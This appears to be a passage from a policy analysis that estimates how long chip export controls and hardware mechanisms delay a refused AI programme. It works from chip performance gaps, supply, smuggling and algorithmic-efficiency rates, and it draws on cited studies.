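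In the last row, the programme also obtains 100,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled covered chips, which work despite their mechanisms. Its uncovered chips cost as much as 600,000 H100-equivalents of covered ones, which leaves enough money to pay smugglers up to four times the legal price. The smuggled chips cut the delay from eight months to six, so the control keeps about three-quarters of its effect even when smugglers supply a tenth of the computing power the programme wanted.

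A mechanism's benefit is only the delay it adds to what existing export controls already cause. If those controls limit the programme to 400,000 H100-equivalents, 100,000 of them smuggled, stopping the smuggling adds only two months. Ending diversion could have cut China's compute by at most a third by the end of 2025. Losing a third of its compute would delay a programme by a little under three months with sixfold gains and a little over four months with threefold gains.

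A programme can also run its chips for longer instead of waiting for better methods. If it has half the compute it wanted, a 90-day training run takes 180 days, which is a delay of three months, compared with five months if it waits for better methods. With a seventh of the compute, the run would finish 18 months late, so waiting is quicker. Long runs also tie up chips that the programme needs for experiments, so they suit someone who wants one model better than a laboratory that wants a series of them.

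### How fast efficiency improves

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, and then fitted the equation

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability and *F* is the number of operations used to train it. The number *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a recipe, so differences in capability come mainly from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

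The same equation suggests that falling from 1 million H100-equivalents to 300,000 would lower a programme's capability by 0.168 × ln(3.33), or about 0.2 units, if its training runs shrank in proportion. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, so on this measure losing 70 per cent of its compute would set the programme back by about the gap between the best model and the tenth-best.

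The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because *k* varies so much between the Llama families. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year. At 50, the eight-month delay shrinks to less than four months. At 1, there are no efficiency gains, so waiting never makes up for the lost chips.

Other estimates are both lower and higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three at roughly three to four times a year, which is why there is a threefold column. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day. At ten times a year, the eight months would become six.

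A faster rate may be more appropriate for a refused user that is following others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that anyone needed to match an existing capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. That amount fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the trends at different capability levels. MIRI expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200. At a factor of 20, the delays of 8 and 13 months become 5 and 8 months.

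The pace may also have changed this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra et al., 2026) studied how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text before later training stages. It found that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If efficiency gains had sped up by the same proportion, every delay in the table would be a seventh as long, so eight months would become five weeks.

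That is probably too pessimistic about the value of chip controls. Larger training runs also reduce the error. OpenAI measured that error only on its own code, and, as Kaplan notes, it does not reflect reinforcement learning. A programme refused chips would also have to learn OpenAI's new methods before it could benefit from them. Still, the faster methods improve and spread, the less a chip shortage delays such a programme.

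### Per chip, per dollar and in total

By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's chip has about 7 times the performance of Huawei's. The gap is only 3.4 times per dollar of purchase price, because Huawei's chip costs perhaps half as much. But the total computing performance of the chips Nvidia makes is 25 times that of Huawei's, because Huawei also makes only a quarter as many chips.

In the model, the gap per dollar helps determine *g*, and total output limits *S*. The gap per chip matters less directly. A programme with weaker chips needs more of them to do the same work, and therefore more buildings, cables and repairs.

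The right value of *g* also depends on whether the chips are used for inference or training. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does the work of three Ascend 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training. If that is right, and each 950DT costs half as much as a GB300, *g* is about 1.5 for inference and 4 to 5 for training. A mechanism could therefore raise a company's costs by up to 50 per cent for inference, or 300 to 400 per cent for training, before the company switched.

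These values depend on uncertain prices, including the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* cites a price of about $16,000 for the 950PR, which has slower memory, so the assumption is at least plausible. A government that wanted companies to switch could also subsidise the chips.

Including electricity would barely change the cost ratio for raw computation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, a Huawei system uses 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. The Nvidia rack draws 145 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for four years costs about $5,600 per chip, while a B300 itself costs roughly $40,000. If the 950DT also used 2.3 times as much power per operation, including electricity would lower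 the ratio only from 3.4 to 3.3.

Software can matter much more. Epoch AI cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. A better inference program for Huawei's chips could therefore lower *g* substantially without new hardware.

The history of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chip suggests why supply can matter more than price. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculate that it had about a third of the H100's performance at about a third of its price. That makes *g* about 1 on purchase price alone. They used a launch price of $44,000 for the H100. At the $25,000 that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, *g* would be 1.7, still a modest gap.

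In Blablová and Rahman's data, more than 90 per cent of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China. Blablová and Rahman consider the shortage of Huawei chips probably the most important reason for Nvidia's dominance. It can't be the only reason, because developers also complained that Huawei's software crashed and was poorly documented, problems that the purchase price doesn't reflect.

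The scarcity of uncovered chips also helps keep permitted users on covered ones. If many wanted to switch, they would bid up the price of uncovered chips until most preferred to stay.

### Large, moderate and vanishing gaps

With a large gap, say *g* of 4 or more, a government can impose strict mechanisms on ordinary buyers without driving them to uncovered chips. Even if uncovered chips are plentiful, a refused user faces a delay of at least nine months at sixfold annual gains. But smuggling is also most profitable when the gap is large. A refused user should be willing to pay up to *g* times the legal price for a working diverted chip, because the same compute from uncovered chips would cost that much. At *g* = 7 a smuggler can charge up to seven times the legal price, while at *g* = 1.2 he can add at most a fifth, unless uncovered chips are also scarce. The mechanisms therefore have to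 withstand richer smugglers and more determined attacks when the gap is large.

When the performance gap is moderate, between about 1.5 and 3, location checks should still drive away few buyers because of cost, but an operating licence could drive away buyers who distrust Washington. If uncovered chips are plentiful, refused users are delayed by only three to seven months. Limiting the example programme to 300,000 H100-equivalents would raise the delay to eight months. In this range, controls on the memory and machines that China needs to make chips may therefore achieve more than a better mechanism on American chips.

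When the performance gap is very small, the result depends almost entirely on the supply of uncovered chips. At *g* = 1.05, with plenty of uncovered chips available, a refused user loses only about ten days. Buyers could still accept a cheap location check rather than switch, but the check would protect very little. If uncovered chips were scarce, the delay would again be eight months.

Uncovered chips might also become the better choice. If *g* is 0.9, permitted users switch to them even when the mechanism costs those users nothing. To keep them, covered chips would have to offer some advantage worth more than 10 per cent of their cost, such as faster export approval or protection against theft. A refused user would also gain by switching, since its budget would buy 11 per cent more compute than before. Restraining that user would then require a mechanism on the rival chips as well, and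 the country that makes them would have to agree.

Even a better chip has little effect if nobody can buy it. In 2022, the Chinese company Biren introduced the BR100, which was slightly faster on paper than the H100, at 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second compared with 989 trillion. Blablová and Rahman note that export restrictions cut off its supply from TSMC and that Biren never made it in large quantities.

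Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind, so *g* for training will probably stay large until 2030. *S* is likely to change more. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for China, a third of Huawei's output in 2030 would be 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents, far more than the example programme could use. Money would then be the programme's main limit, and a state could shorten the delay by spending more.

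### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a refused programme's efficiency improves as fast as everyone else's. It may improve more slowly, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, against an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. Those runs are tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated the comparison near the frontier. If the pattern holds there, a programme reduced to a seventh of its compute would wait longer than 13 months.

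Copying other laboratories' algorithms helps a programme that is short of chips, but perhaps less than it seems. If the programme would have copied the same methods even with a million H100-equivalents, copying makes both the smaller and the larger version of the project more efficient and leaves the delay between them unchanged. Distillation may be different because it mainly helps followers. A programme that relies on it may lose little from a chip shortage until it tries to overtake the leaders.

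The model also assumes that the programme's chip supply stays fixed while it waits. Huawei's production will nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 to 1.5 million chips. If each year the programme's supply doubles and methods become six times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the eight-month delay falls to less than six months.

These gains keep reducing the compute needed to reach any one dangerous capability that a government wants to block. At sixfold gains each year, a model that takes 300,000 H100-equivalents to train this year would take 50,000 next year and about 8,000 the year after. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more compute over time, or monitor a great deal from the start.

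In a race, the programme has to keep up with a leader whose compute keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. With sixfold efficiency gains as well, the leader's effective compute grows 30-fold a year. A programme with 300,000 H100-equivalents against the leader's million would start about four months behind. If its chip supply only doubled each year, the lag would grow to 11 months after two years.

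As a rough check, the same formula puts a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute eight months behind, close to the seven months by which Chinese models trail on average in Epoch AI's index. Anthropic reached the frontier this year with fairly small training runs, so the leader's runs may no longer be growing fivefold. If so, the programme would fall behind more slowly, but it would still have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.
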